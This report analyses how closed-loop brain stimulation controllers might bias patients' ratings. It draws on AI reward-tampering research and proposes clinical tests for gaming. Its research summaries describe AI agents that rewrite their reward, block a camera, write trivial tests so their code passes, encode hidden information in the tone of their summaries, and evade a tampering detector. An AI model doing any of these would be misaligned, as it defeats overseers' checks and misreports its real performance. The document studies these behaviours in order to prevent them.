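The main outcome scale was the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), on which a score below 10 counted as remission. The patient's score fell from 33 before treatment to 14 after 12 days, and to below 10 several months later. Her score on a six-item depression scale fell from 12 to 1 by the morning after treatment began.

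That is a striking recovery for someone whom other treatments had failed. Scangos and colleagues put the one-year remission rate under usual treatment at about 3.5%. But the comparison between the weeks before and after treatment uses very little baseline data, since the averages for self-rated depression came from 3 ratings before and 31 after.

The trigger signal provides no independent check on the scale. The team chose gamma activity because it tracked the patient's self-ratings, then judged the treatment by ratings and interviews that also relied on her account. If stimulation had made her more willing to call a bad day tolerable, her scores and any brain signal associated with that judgement could have improved together. A good match between the signal and the scale therefore can't show whether her mood improved or her reporting changed.

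The separate leads kept stimulation from acting directly on the tissue next to the sensor. This makes one route to gaming less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the two regions are closely connected. In five test sessions with suitable recordings, gamma activity fell only in the two where symptoms improved. This is encouraging, but five sessions can't establish that a fall in gamma activity always means a better mood.

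The choice of settings also depended partly on how stimulation felt. Stimulation had its strongest effect at a pair of contacts where the patient described it as pleasurable or energizing, and she preferred that pair. For treatment, the team used bursts too weak and short for her to notice, which makes it less likely that she was responding to a pleasant sensation. She did not know the location or settings of the stimulation, but the clinicians were not always blinded.

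The closed loop's contribution is also unclear. Over two months, the device detected its trigger an average of 468 times a day, with a standard deviation of 206, and the team capped treatment at 300 bursts a day. If the daily counts were roughly normal and stayed at that level during treatment, the device would have reached its cap on about four days in five. On those days she would have received the same 30 minutes of stimulation however depressed she was.

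*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a follow-on trial that should help with that question. The trial includes a blinded crossover between closed-loop stimulation and fixed intermittent stimulation. If both bias the patient's judgement equally, the bias will cancel in the comparison, leaving the effect of timing. The trial could then show that one form of stimulation works better, but not how much of the improvement reported under both is real.

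Earlier trials of constant stimulation show why controls matter. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports that two large trials stopped early after interim analyses found no significant difference between active stimulation and control. Yet *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which half of 275 patients were long-term responders. Expectation could explain part of that gap, and so could benefits that appeared only after the controlled phase ended. As of July 2025, no regulator had approved DBS for depression.

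*Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* describes a trial in which 26 patients received at least six months of open treatment, which gave any benefit time to appear, and then two weeks each of active and sham stimulation. If patients could not tell the two apart and their scores worsened only on sham, expectation would be unlikely to explain the difference. The difference could still come from stimulation altering patients' judgement, because that effect would also fade when stimulation stopped.

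Scores on a depression scale can't fall below zero, so a patient who has recovered and one who has become hypomanic may both score close to zero. Like the flat reward for beta power, such a scale gives a controller no direct incentive to push further, but it also doesn't show when mood has risen too far, which a separate mania scale would.

Researchers disagree about where the target should lie. In the Nautilus extract, Helen Mayberg, who pioneered DBS for depression, says she aims to raise patients from minus 10 to 0, after which their lives are their own responsibility. She warns that patients whose reward system is stimulated will demand ever more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates a reward pathway, considers the inability to feel pleasure the central symptom of depression. He says his team has never seen hypomania in these patients. A controller built on Mayberg's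 view would stop when the distress was gone, whereas one built on Schläpfer's would need to measure pleasure and therefore set some limit on it.

### Whose judgement should count

Patients may judge the same setting differently depending on which stimulation they are receiving. The table gives invented ratings for three settings, each judged by the patient once while living under setting A and again under setting B.

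| Setting judged | Rating while under A | Rating while under B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

A controller normally collects each rating while the setting being rated is running, so it would compare the 8 for A with the 9 for B and choose B. But the patient gave those ratings in two states of mind with different standards, and under A the patient strongly prefers A. The controller's choice of setting therefore affects both what the patient rates and how the patient rates it. Decoupled approval, a proposal from research on reward tampering, would separate these effects by collecting feedback on an action other than the one being carried out.

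Meier and D'Sa discuss such conflicts in decisions about medical treatment. In their hypothetical example, a woman refuses major cancer surgery while her stimulator is on and lowering her mood, then favours it when the device is off. They set out five ways to respond, and their arguments also apply to ratings of stimulation.

One option is to trust the stimulated person, who has to live with the result. Meier and D'Sa's first strategy is to follow the preference the patient expresses in their usual device state, partly because the patient is then most likely to remain content with the decision. They add that a device can become part of someone's identity over time, so a preference formed under stimulation may be authentic. *Losing Meaning* notes that researchers still dispute how far DBS causes unintended personality changes, so clinicians have no general reason to dismiss what a stimulated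 patient wants.

However, illness or a new setting can change the usual state. A learning controller makes this worse because there is no usual state until its search ends. The controller could also settle on stimulation whose main effect is to make the patient approve of the stimulation. The woman who stimulated herself compulsively wanted more current for much of the time she was being stimulated.

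One view is that we should trust the person's unstimulated judgment, because the controller has no immediate influence on someone whose device is off. *Manipulation of mental competence* describes a case that shows the appeal of this view. Without stimulation, a man was competent but bedridden. With it, he could move but was manic, and his doctors found no setting in between. They asked him to decide while he was unstimulated, and he chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital. A rule that maximized either his movement or his mental capacity would have left out his reasons for that choice.

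Switching a device off does not make the patient a neutral judge, though. It can bring back pain, immobility or seizures, any of which may impair judgement. For a patient with depression, it may restore the hopelessness that the treatment relieved, and she might then reject an effective treatment because she no longer believes anything can help. Some changes in the brain also last after the device is off, and the patient remembers the stimulated state and knows that treatment has stopped. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, that knowledge alone was associated with worse movement. A washout lets the direct effects of stimulation fade but can't remove all of these influences.

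Meier and D'Sa recommend checking preferences with the device on and off, rather than trusting either answer alone. If the answers agree, no further investigation is needed, although agreement can't rule out an error common to both states, such as unawareness of dyskinesia. If the answers conflict, the clinician can record the patient's reasons in one state and present them in the other. This could help a patient see that a preference depends on a temporary mood. But the answers may still conflict, and the patient can only be asked again with the device on or off. A relative or clinician could judge which answer fits the patient's life better, but clinicians rarely know a patient that well, and relatives have interests of their own.

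When a patient's answers conflict, always favouring the earliest or the latest one settles the matter partly on timing alone. The law in England and Wales favours the latest decision made with capacity, which lets patients use what they have learned. But under an autonomous controller, patients give their latest answer in a state the controller has just produced. Agreeing early on which outcomes are acceptable limits the controller's influence, though it may bind patients to expectations they formed before they knew what treatment was like.

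Meier and D'Sa's remaining strategy is to redesign the options until the patient chooses the same one in both states. A controller could do something similar by requiring the patient to rate a setting at least 6 in both states. In the table, this excludes A and B and leaves C, which is not the patient's favourite in either state but is acceptable in both. The rule leaves fewer settings to choose from, and sometimes none. A severely depressed patient might rate every setting below 6 while unstimulated, and the rule would then withhold treatment from the person who most needed it.

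For Parkinson's disease, requiring agreement often works because errors, falls and all-day movement can help resolve a conflict between the patient's answers. For depression, comparable measures can show whether a patient is working, sleeping and seeing friends, but not whether she is right to find her life worthwhile. Before the search, she and her clinician could at least agree on what would count as too much, such as several nights without sleep or spending beyond a set amount. Someone other than the controller would have to enforce these limits, and she would need a way to revise them that did not depend on that day's stimulation setting.

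## What reward-tampering research proposes

In reinforcement learning, an agent is any system that learns which actions earn reward. Researchers in the field study the general problem of agents that can influence the feedback they learn from, and biased ratings from stimulated patients are one case of it. The researchers had software and robots in mind, so each proposal needs checking against the way a stimulated patient gives feedback.

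Trained AI systems sometimes tamper with their reward, though the evidence is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes language models that learned to game a series of tasks and then rewrote their own reward in under 1% of cases, in a training set-up that may not arise naturally.

### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every state of the world two rewards. The true reward is what the designer cares about, and the observed reward is what the agent receives. A corruption function *C*, which can differ between states, turns one into the other:

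observed reward = *C*ₛ(true reward)

In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, *C* returns 1 whatever the true reward is, and elsewhere it returns the true reward. For a controller that learns from ratings, the state includes the current stimulation, and *C* is the effect of that stimulation on the patient's rating.

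Collecting more ratings does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. With rewards between 0 and 1, the proof pairs each world with another in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent observes the same numbers. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, and a policy that earns a lot of true reward in one earns little in the other. Similarly, a patient whose rating rises from 4 to 9 could be much better, or elated and no better.

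Any solution therefore has to assume that some of the feedback is trustworthy. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a solution difficult because its states are "self-observing", meaning the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a state inflates its own reward, the agent gets no feedback from other states that could reveal the error. The same problem arises when patients rate only the stimulation setting they are on.

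### Tracing the routes with causal diagrams

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for tampering with causal influence diagrams. These show the agent's decisions, the quantities it maximizes and everything else that matters, with arrows for what affects what. An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the score. A controller that learns from ratings has at least two such paths:

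settings → patient's condition → rating → score

settings → patient's judgement → rating → score

In a causal diagram, an outcome measure is fully independent if every path from the settings to the score passes through the patient's condition. A diagram can show that an incentive is absent, but a path shows only that influence is possible, not that it is large. Leaving out an arrow also assumes that there is no direct effect. The diagram for a wrist accelerometer needs no arrow through the patient's judgement, but it does need one from the settings to the score if stimulation makes the wrist muscles contract.

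Everitt and colleagues classify tampering by the part of the feedback process it changes. Input tampering corrupts the information that reaches the reward function. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. In a neural controller, the equivalents are artefacts and local suppression of beta power.

Reward-function tampering changes the rule that turns this information into a score. An implant that can only deliver pulses cannot rewrite a formula in its own software. But if the score is a patient's rating, the patient's judgement is part of the rule, and pulses can change it. Real examples from Everitt and colleagues include rats that stimulated their own brains until they forgot to eat and sleep. They also cite the case of the woman who compulsively stimulated her thalamus.

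In feedback tampering, a system influences the person whose answers train its reward function. Everitt and colleagues count this as a kind of reward-function tampering because it changes the reward function that training produces. Distinguishing it from direct changes to the software is useful for neural stimulation, because an engineer can lock the software but can't keep the patient's standards from changing.

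Reward-tampering research suggests countering input tampering by scoring the agent's overall belief about the world instead of its latest reading. A controller that had seen beta power fall while tremor continued could learn to trust a low beta reading less. This works only if some observations reveal the true state, so a controller that never receives an outcome measure cannot correct its belief.

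Reward-tampering research also identifies a drawback of using separate measurements. If an agent is scored on the same observation it uses to choose its actions, it loses useful information by corrupting that observation, which discourages tampering. Scoring it on a different observation removes this deterrent. Separating the outcome measure from the sensed signal is therefore not enough, and the controller must also be unable to tamper with it.

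One remedy for reward-function tampering is to have the agent judge all future plans by its current reward function. In a clinic, the team could train a model to predict a patient's ratings, using data from sessions on the clinician's setting, then freeze the model while the controller searches. The controller would gain nothing by changing the patient's standards, because the model would not be updated to reflect the change. The controller could still exploit the model's inputs, and if those included beta power, all the weaknesses of beta power would return.

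A related remedy scores each setting by the reward function that would have existed if a fixed, safe policy had been running all along. For stimulation, this means predicting how the patient would have rated each setting after spending the same months on the clinician's setting. Both remedies can miss a legitimate change of mind. A patient may discover after a month that slurred speech bothers him more than he expected, and neither the frozen nor the hypothetical ratings would reflect that.

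### How decoupled approval works

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action that an agent carries out from the action that it learns about. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that already accounts for its later consequences, so the agent can simply favour the action with the highest approval. Each step of learning goes as follows:

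1. The agent observes the current state *s*.
2. It draws an action *a* from its policy *π*, and independently draws another action *k* from the same policy.
3. It carries out *a* and asks the supervisor about *k*.
4. It receives the score *d*(*k*) + *b*(*a*), where *d* is the supervisor's true approval and *b* is any corruption that carrying out *a* has caused.
5. It makes *k* more or less likely in future according to this score, and learns nothing directly about *a*.

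If *θ* stands for the policy's parameters and *α* for the step size, the update is:

*θ* ← *θ* + *α*(*d*(*k*) + *b*(*a*))∇ln *π*(*k* | *s*)

The gradient ∇ln *π*(*k* | *s*) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make *k* more likely. The average contribution of the corruption to the update is:

E[*b*(*a*)∇ln *π*(*k* | *s*)] = E[*b*(*a*)] · E[∇ln *π*(*k* | *s*)] = E[*b*(*a*)] · 0 = 0

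The first step holds because the agent drew *a* and *k* independently. The second holds because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some lowers the others by the same total. In an ordinary method, *k* and *a* are the same action, so the first step fails and the agent learns to repeat whatever inflates its score.

The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the answer no matter which action is asked about, but the supervisor need not notice the tampering.

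Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
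| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Replacing long-term reward with approval cut the tampering rate from 78% to 18%. An agent trained on approval threw a block if it came across one, but did not go looking for one. Decoupling cut the rate further, to 6%, the same as for an agent that had no reason to tamper and presumably bumped into the blocks by accident.

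The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector missed. An artefact detector in an implant could fail the same way if the controller's training included a penalty for triggering it.

Conditions in these experiments favoured the method. The supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. By contrast, a patient in the Duke trial gave only one rating every 5 to 20 minutes.

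### Asking a patient about a different setting

Under decoupled approval, a stimulation controller would deliver one setting and ask the patient about another, chosen independently. Suppose it picks setting A or the stronger setting B with equal probability. The patient's true approval is 6 for A and 4 for B, but being on B lifts the patient's mood and adds 3 points to every answer.

| Setting delivered | Answer about A | Answer about B |
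|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 7.5 | 5.5 |

An ordinary controller compares the rating of 6 for A, given while the patient is on A, with the rating of 7 for B, given while on B, and learns to prefer B. The decoupled controller compares the average ratings for each setting and finds the true gap of 2 points in favour of A. Decoupled approval therefore still works when the reporting error depends on the setting the patient is on, provided the error does not depend on the setting being asked about. A lift in mood that persists from last week's setting also cancels out, because it is unrelated to which setting today's question asks about.

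Now suppose that B makes the patient favour strong stimulation in particular, so that it adds 3 points to answers about B and nothing to answers about A. Uesato and colleagues call an action of this kind "self-aggrandizing", and acknowledge that it violates their assumption. If the controller delivers B a fraction *p* of the time, the average answer about A is 6 and the average answer about B is:

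4 + 3*p*

The controller moves towards A if *p* is below two-thirds and towards B if *p* is above it. Each move makes another in the same direction more likely, so the result depends on where the controller starts. A controller that starts close to a clinician's policy of mostly using A would stay with A, which is a reason to combine decoupled approval with conservative updates. But if the clinician's usual setting is the one that inflates its own evaluation, the same combination would keep the controller on that setting.

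Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling could still prevent tampering if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. The two-thirds threshold illustrates why, but a larger bias would lower it. If the bias were 8 points instead of 3, the controller would move towards B whenever it delivered B more than a quarter of the time.

Even a uniform lift can cause problems in practice. On a scale from 1 to 10, a lift of 5 points would turn answers of 6 and 4 into 10 and 9, shrinking the gap from 2 points to 1, because the patient cannot answer 11. The lift also adds noise because it varies between sessions, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the table. If ordinary rating noise is the same size, the variance doubles and the controller needs about twice as many ratings. Asking about both settings in the same session avoids this noise, because the lift raises both answers equally and cancels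 out of the difference.

A harder problem is that a patient on A may have no idea how B would feel. Uesato and colleagues warn that supervisors may find it harder to judge an action whose results they haven't seen, and a patient cannot tell from a description how a new pulse width will feel. If the patient has already tried B, the answer depends on memory. Someone who was euphoric on B may remember it as a good day. Decoupling does not remove this bias, because it affects every later answer about B.

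Video could help with visible symptoms. A patient on A could watch and rate a recording of themselves walking while on B. A recording does not convey stiffness, pain or mood, so this would suit tremor much better than depression.

If a controller always picks the same setting in a given state, it delivers the same setting it asks about, and the method reduces to ordinary approval. The Duke team's deterministic policies would therefore need some randomness. Alternatively, the controller could keep delivering the clinician's setting and vary only the setting it asks about. This would avoid experimenting on the patient, but the patient would have to judge settings they have never felt.

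Decoupling also works only with judgements, so protecting a neural score from tampering requires another method. A patient on A can give an opinion about B, but an implant delivering A cannot measure beta power on B.

### Several sources of feedback

Decoupled approval builds on a broader idea from the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, which is to let an agent learn about each state from several others. If at most *q* states corrupt the feedback the agent receives in them, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states of any kind. In the second case, uncorrupted observations outnumber corrupt ones, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

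If at most one setting distorts a patient's judgement, for example, the controller needs ratings of B from three settings. Ratings of 4, 4 and 9 would give 4. Real ratings are noisy and rarely agree exactly, so a clinic would take the median, which still limits how far one distorted rating can shift the result.

The limit on corrupt states is hard to defend for stimulation. If every effective setting lifts the patient's mood, most vantage points are corrupt and the majority is wrong. Everitt and colleagues say their assumption suits sensory errors, which depend on where the agent is, better than misjudgements by the supervisor. A patient's fond memory of B is closer to a misjudgement, because it persists at every setting.

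A setting where the feedback is known to be reliable would be more valuable than additional ratings. In the theory, this might be a laboratory where engineers can make sure that nothing interferes with the feedback. A visit with the stimulator off does not provide such a setting, because untreated illness can also distort the patient's judgement. A clinician's assessment comes closer, since stimulation can affect it only through the patient.

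When no extra sources are available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation. The agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of taking the highest. If *q* of *n* states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most:

1 − (1 − √(*q*/*n*))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the limit is 0.06. With one corrupt setting in 31, the number searched in the simulated bandit study, the limit rises to 0.33. Quantilisation therefore offers little assurance in a search this small, and none if stimulation biases the ratings of many settings.

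### Objectives that leave out a causal path

A designer can give the controller no credit for benefits it obtains by the wrong means, instead of cleaning up the feedback. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. Their main example is a recommendation system that could make its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to them. A patient's mood and standards of judgement fit this description well.

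The method compares each action with a default action. It calculates the reward that would follow if the action had its normal effects on everything except the delicate part, which stays as it would have been under the default. For stimulation, the default could be the clinician's setting:

score(*θ*) = rating(condition under *θ*, judgement under the clinician's setting)

Suppose the clinician's setting gives the patient a condition of 5 and doesn't bias the ratings. One new setting gives a condition of 6 but biases ratings upward by 2, so the patient reports 8. Another gives a condition of 7 with no bias. A controller that maximizes the reported rating chooses the first new setting, while one that maximizes a path-specific objective scores the two settings 6 and 7 and chooses the second.

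Nobody can observe the score directly, because it combines the effects of two settings that the patient cannot receive at once. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single time step, so a designer needs a causal model of how stimulation changes mood and how mood changes ratings. For one session and one visible symptom, the video test comes close to measuring the score, because the patient, while on the clinician's setting, judges movement recorded under the new setting.

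A controller with no incentive to change a patient's mood can still change it. The setting with the best movement score could make the patient manic, and the objective would neither reward nor penalize this. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be relatively stable because most people can think critically. Mood during subthalamic stimulation meets this requirement poorly, since mania can occur even when no optimizer is targeting it. A controller for this stimulation would need a separate constraint on mood.

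The method also requires someone to specify which path is illegitimate. A designer can reasonably exclude changes in judgement from a rating of movement, but not from a rating of depression, because some of those changes are part of the recovery.

### Short horizons and human approval

Some tampering takes several steps. For example, a controller could choose settings that raise a patient's mood this week to earn better ratings next week. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) aim to remove the incentive for such plans. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Rewards that arrive later don't affect the action's score. The agent can still behave in a far-sighted way, but only by following plans that make sense to the overseer in advance.

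They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of thorough ones.
- A language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summaries. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and MONA did not.
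- In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw this happen. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera and collected the reward twice. With a horizon of one step, it did the job as intended.

In the grid world, inaccurate approval could still produce good behaviour, although the agent then needed a horizon of more than one step.

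For stimulation, MONA would be most relevant to learned policies that maximize reward over long periods, because Bayesian optimization and bandit algorithms already score each setting on its own test and cannot plan to improve a later rating. A short horizon does not prevent single-step tampering, and Farquhar and colleagues state that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves the current action. The pulse that relieves a symptom can alter the patient's judgement in the same session, so a patient would be a poor overseer.

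A clinician would be a better overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as long as the overseer can accurately evaluate. No clinician can approve a change in current every two seconds, but a month between visits may be too long, because a controller that learns during the month could carry out its entire plan within one step. A clinician could more easily evaluate a fixed rule for the coming month than permission to keep learning.

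MONA also conflicts with using clinical outcomes as objectives. In a further experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of a decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and the tampering returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good beforehand, not on its results.

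Giving up outcome data would be a significant loss in medicine, because clinicians cannot predict well how a setting will suit a particular patient and often need several sessions to adjust it. A controller trained only on their predictions would be hard to corrupt but would inherit their mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of trade-off for future systems with superhuman abilities but do not recommend MONA for current ones. Neural controllers have a narrower range of actions than those future systems, so the case for giving up outcome data is weaker still.

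### When there is no single true preference

These methods assume that a true reward exists behind the corrupted one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person's reward function can change over time, so they may value the same event differently later, and the AI system's actions can influence these changes. The paper compares eight definitions of acting well for such a system and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

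The difficulty appears when decoupled approval is applied to the invented patient whose opinions depended on the current setting. That patient rated settings A, B and C at 8, 4 and 7 while under A, and at 5, 9 and 7 under B. The table gives each setting's average rating when the controller divides the patient's time between A and B.

| Share of time on B | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
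|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.25 | 5.25 | 7 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 75% | 5.75 | 7.75 | 7 |

A controller learns to prefer whichever of A or B it uses most at the start. Uesato and colleagues would treat the change in the patient's opinions as a corruption of the patient's true approval. But if the patient endorses each set of opinions while holding it, there is no true approval for the method to recover. The average then depends on how the controller divided the patient's time between A and B, unless someone fixes the weight of each set of opinions before the search begins.

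## Testing a running controller for gaming

A clinic can look for gaming in a patient who is already using a learned policy. It switches the patient between the learned policy and the clinician's baseline policy, then compares the two on both the controller's score and an outcome measure that the controller never receives:

Δ*S* = average score on the learned policy − average score on the baseline policy

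Δ*Y* = average outcome on the learned policy − average outcome on the baseline policy

The controller is gaming if Δ*S* is positive and Δ*Y* is zero or negative. Δ*S* is easy to estimate because the controller records its score continuously, so most of the work goes into estimating Δ*Y*.

If the score also rewards saving energy, the clinic has to look at beta power and energy separately, because a controller that used less current and left symptoms unchanged would improve its score without gaming it.

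### Setting up the comparison

The outcome measure has to stay hidden from the controller during retraining as well as during use. If engineers train the next policy on logs that include a wrist sensor's data, that policy can learn to exploit the sensor's errors. Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend that future controllers take in data from wearable sensors and patients' own reports. Those data could improve control, but a measure used as an input can no longer serve as a held-out check.

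The learned policy must stay fixed during the test. The controller can still change the current every few seconds, but if the policy also changes, the results from the first and last weeks come from different treatments.

Suppose the clinic divides the trial into pairs of weeks and flips a coin to decide which week of each pair uses the learned policy. Comparing the two weeks within each pair removes most of the effect of slow changes such as disease progression. The coin flips prevent the learned policy from always coming second, when the patient has had more practice at the tests.

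Randomizing also allows a simple significance test. If the two policies were equally good, the chance that one would win every pair would be 2/2ᵏ, where *k* is the number of pairs. That is 6.3% for five pairs and 3.1% for six, so this test needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 5% level.

### Washout and withdrawal

Beta power can fall within seconds of a change in stimulation, but outcomes respond at very different speeds. Tremor can return within seconds, as it did in two of the Duke patients, while mood can take days or weeks to change. A test that switched policies every hour could detect a change in tremor, but if a new policy improved the score at once and took a week to relieve depression, the clinic would see no change in mood and mistake the slow benefit for gaming.

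The effects of the previous policy also carry over into the next period, so the clinic should discard the data from the first part of each period, called the washout. If those effects halve every day, a quarter remains after two days and an eighth after three. Any remaining effect makes the two policies look more alike, which can hide harm as well as benefit. The washout has to be long enough for the slowest-changing outcome in the test.

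Turning the stimulator off for the washout can be dangerous. The man who chose to have stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital was bedridden without it, and a patient with depression could relapse. A test for gaming doesn't need an off period, because the patient can spend the washout on the next policy. However, the test then can't detect gaming that the two policies share.

Returning to the baseline also carries some risk. DBS often lets patients take less medication, so a doctor may have lowered the dose while the patient was doing well on the learned policy. The old baseline might then undertreat the patient. The clinic should keep medication constant during the test, as ADAPT-PD did, and recheck the baseline after any dose change.

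### Blinding the patient and the rater

Patients may recognize which policy is running from tingling, changes in their speech or the rise and fall of the current. This matters because expectation can change the symptoms themselves, as it did in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. They switched the stimulator on briefly before every blinded period, which disguises a sensation felt only at the start of stimulation but not one that lasts throughout it.

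Blinding the rater is easier. A clinician can score videos of the patient in random order without knowing which week each one came from.

The clinic can check the patient's blinding by asking the patient in every period to guess which policy is running. Over 40 periods, a patient with no information would have about a 2% chance of guessing correctly 27 or more times. Guessing that well doesn't prove that the blinding failed, because a patient who feels much better may correctly infer the policy from the improvement. The guesses are easier to interpret if the clinic asks on the first day of each period, before most of the benefit has appeared.

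### How many observations the test needs

If the observations are independent, the number needed for each policy is approximately:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² = 15.7/*d*²

Here *d* is the effect size (Cohen's *d*) for the difference between the policies. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power).

| Effect size | Observations per policy | Total | Time at one a day |
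|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 32 | 1 month |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 4 months |
| 0.3 | 174 | 348 | 11 months |
| 0.185 | 458 | 916 | 2.5 years |

The last row uses the effect size of 0.185 that Dastin-van Rijn and Widge calculated for an earlier study in which DBS shortened reaction times. The effect was highly statistically significant but small compared with the variation between trials. Most effects in their review were below 0.5, so a clinic should expect to need the larger numbers in the table.

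The clinic chooses the effect size by deciding how large a change would matter. Koeglsperger and colleagues put a gain of about an hour a day of good "on" time, as recorded in a diary, near the lower end of published estimates of a clinically important change. If a patient's good "on" time has a day-to-day standard deviation of two hours, a one-hour gain is an effect size of 0.5, and the test needs 63 diary days on each policy.

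But diary days from one patient are not independent. A cold or a run of bad nights can affect a whole week, so seven entries from that week contain less information than seven from different weeks. If *m* is the number of usable entries per week and *c* is the correlation between entries from the same week, the number of observations has to be multiplied by:

1 + (*m* − 1)*c*

If the clinic discards the first two days of each week as washout, five entries remain. With a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so the test needs 113 days on each policy instead of 63. At five usable days a week, that takes 23 weeks per policy, or 46 weeks in total.

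Collecting more entries per week helps only up to a point, because a bad week affects every entry from that week. With the same correlation, the clinic would still need 13 weeks per policy even with unlimited entries. Switching policies more often would help more, but only if the outcome responds quickly enough to allow a short washout.

A result from one patient also applies only to that patient. It is enough to decide whether to keep that patient's policy, but estimating how often a learning algorithm games its score would require results from many patients.

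### Controllers can change faster than tests can finish

The simulated optimizers in Dastin-van Rijn and Widge's study chose a new setting after every trial, for 1,200 trials. Comparing two settings on reaction time would take 916 trials if the effect size were 0.185. Such an optimizer could therefore try hundreds of settings in the time it takes to test one. The Duke team retrained its policies much more slowly, between monthly visits, but could still have done so about ten times during a 46-week test.

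One solution is to let the controller propose new policies at any time but adopt one only after it passes a test. If the test took most of a year, the patient would receive few updates, and some would be out of date by the time they passed.

The clinic could instead test the whole learning process by comparing periods when the controller can learn with periods on the baseline. This allows updates during the test, but the result is an average over many versions. If the versions in the first half of the test added 1.5 hours of good time a day and those in the second half removed 0.5 hours, the average would be a gain of 0.5 hours a day, even though the final version was harmful.

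A manufacturer can finish the test sooner by pooling data from several patients. If 126 patients each provided one independent observation, half on each policy, the test for an effect size of 0.5 could finish as soon as the washout ended. But using different patients for each policy adds variation between people, so the same one-hour gain would be a smaller effect size unless each patient tried both policies. Pooling also works poorly when the controller games its score differently in each patient, because a loss in a few patients may barely change the average.

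Large losses are much quicker to detect. At an effect size of 2, four independent observations per policy are enough, so a clinic could catch a return of severe tremor within days. A policy that slightly worsened sleep or memory could run for a year or more before a test detected it.

### Deciding in advance when to return to baseline

A team that has spent months training a policy will be tempted to explain away a bad result, so it should write down before the test what result will end the policy's use. In the diary example, suppose the team decides that the learned policy must provide a real gain and that a gain of less than one hour is not worth having. The 46-week test would estimate the change in good time to within about 0.7 hours either way. The table shows what the team would conclude from different results if beta power improved in each case.

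| Change in good time (hours a day) | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +1.1 | 0.4 to 1.8 | Keep the learned policy |
| +0.5 | −0.2 to 1.2 | Inconclusive |
| +0.1 | −0.6 to 0.8 | Return to baseline, since a one-hour gain is unlikely |
| −0.9 | −1.6 to −0.2 | Return to baseline, since the patient is worse off |

If the learned policy provides no benefit, this test will send the patient back to the baseline 80% of the time, be inconclusive 17.5% of the time and wrongly keep the policy 2.5% of the time.

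The team also has to decide what to do after an inconclusive result. Returning to the baseline protects the patient from gaming, but if a policy really adds an hour a day, the team will still discard it about 20% of the time. A controller intended to save energy needs a different rule, because it can be worthwhile without improving symptoms. The team could test it for non-inferiority, with a margin set in advance.

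Waiting until the end of the test to check the results exposes the patient to a bad policy for longer than necessary, but checking early creates false alarms. If two policies are equally good and the team tests the accumulating data at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, it will find a significant difference 14% of the time, or 19% with ten batches. Using a threshold of 1.6% at each of five checks brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%, but a test that runs to the end must then be nearly a quarter longer to keep the same power.

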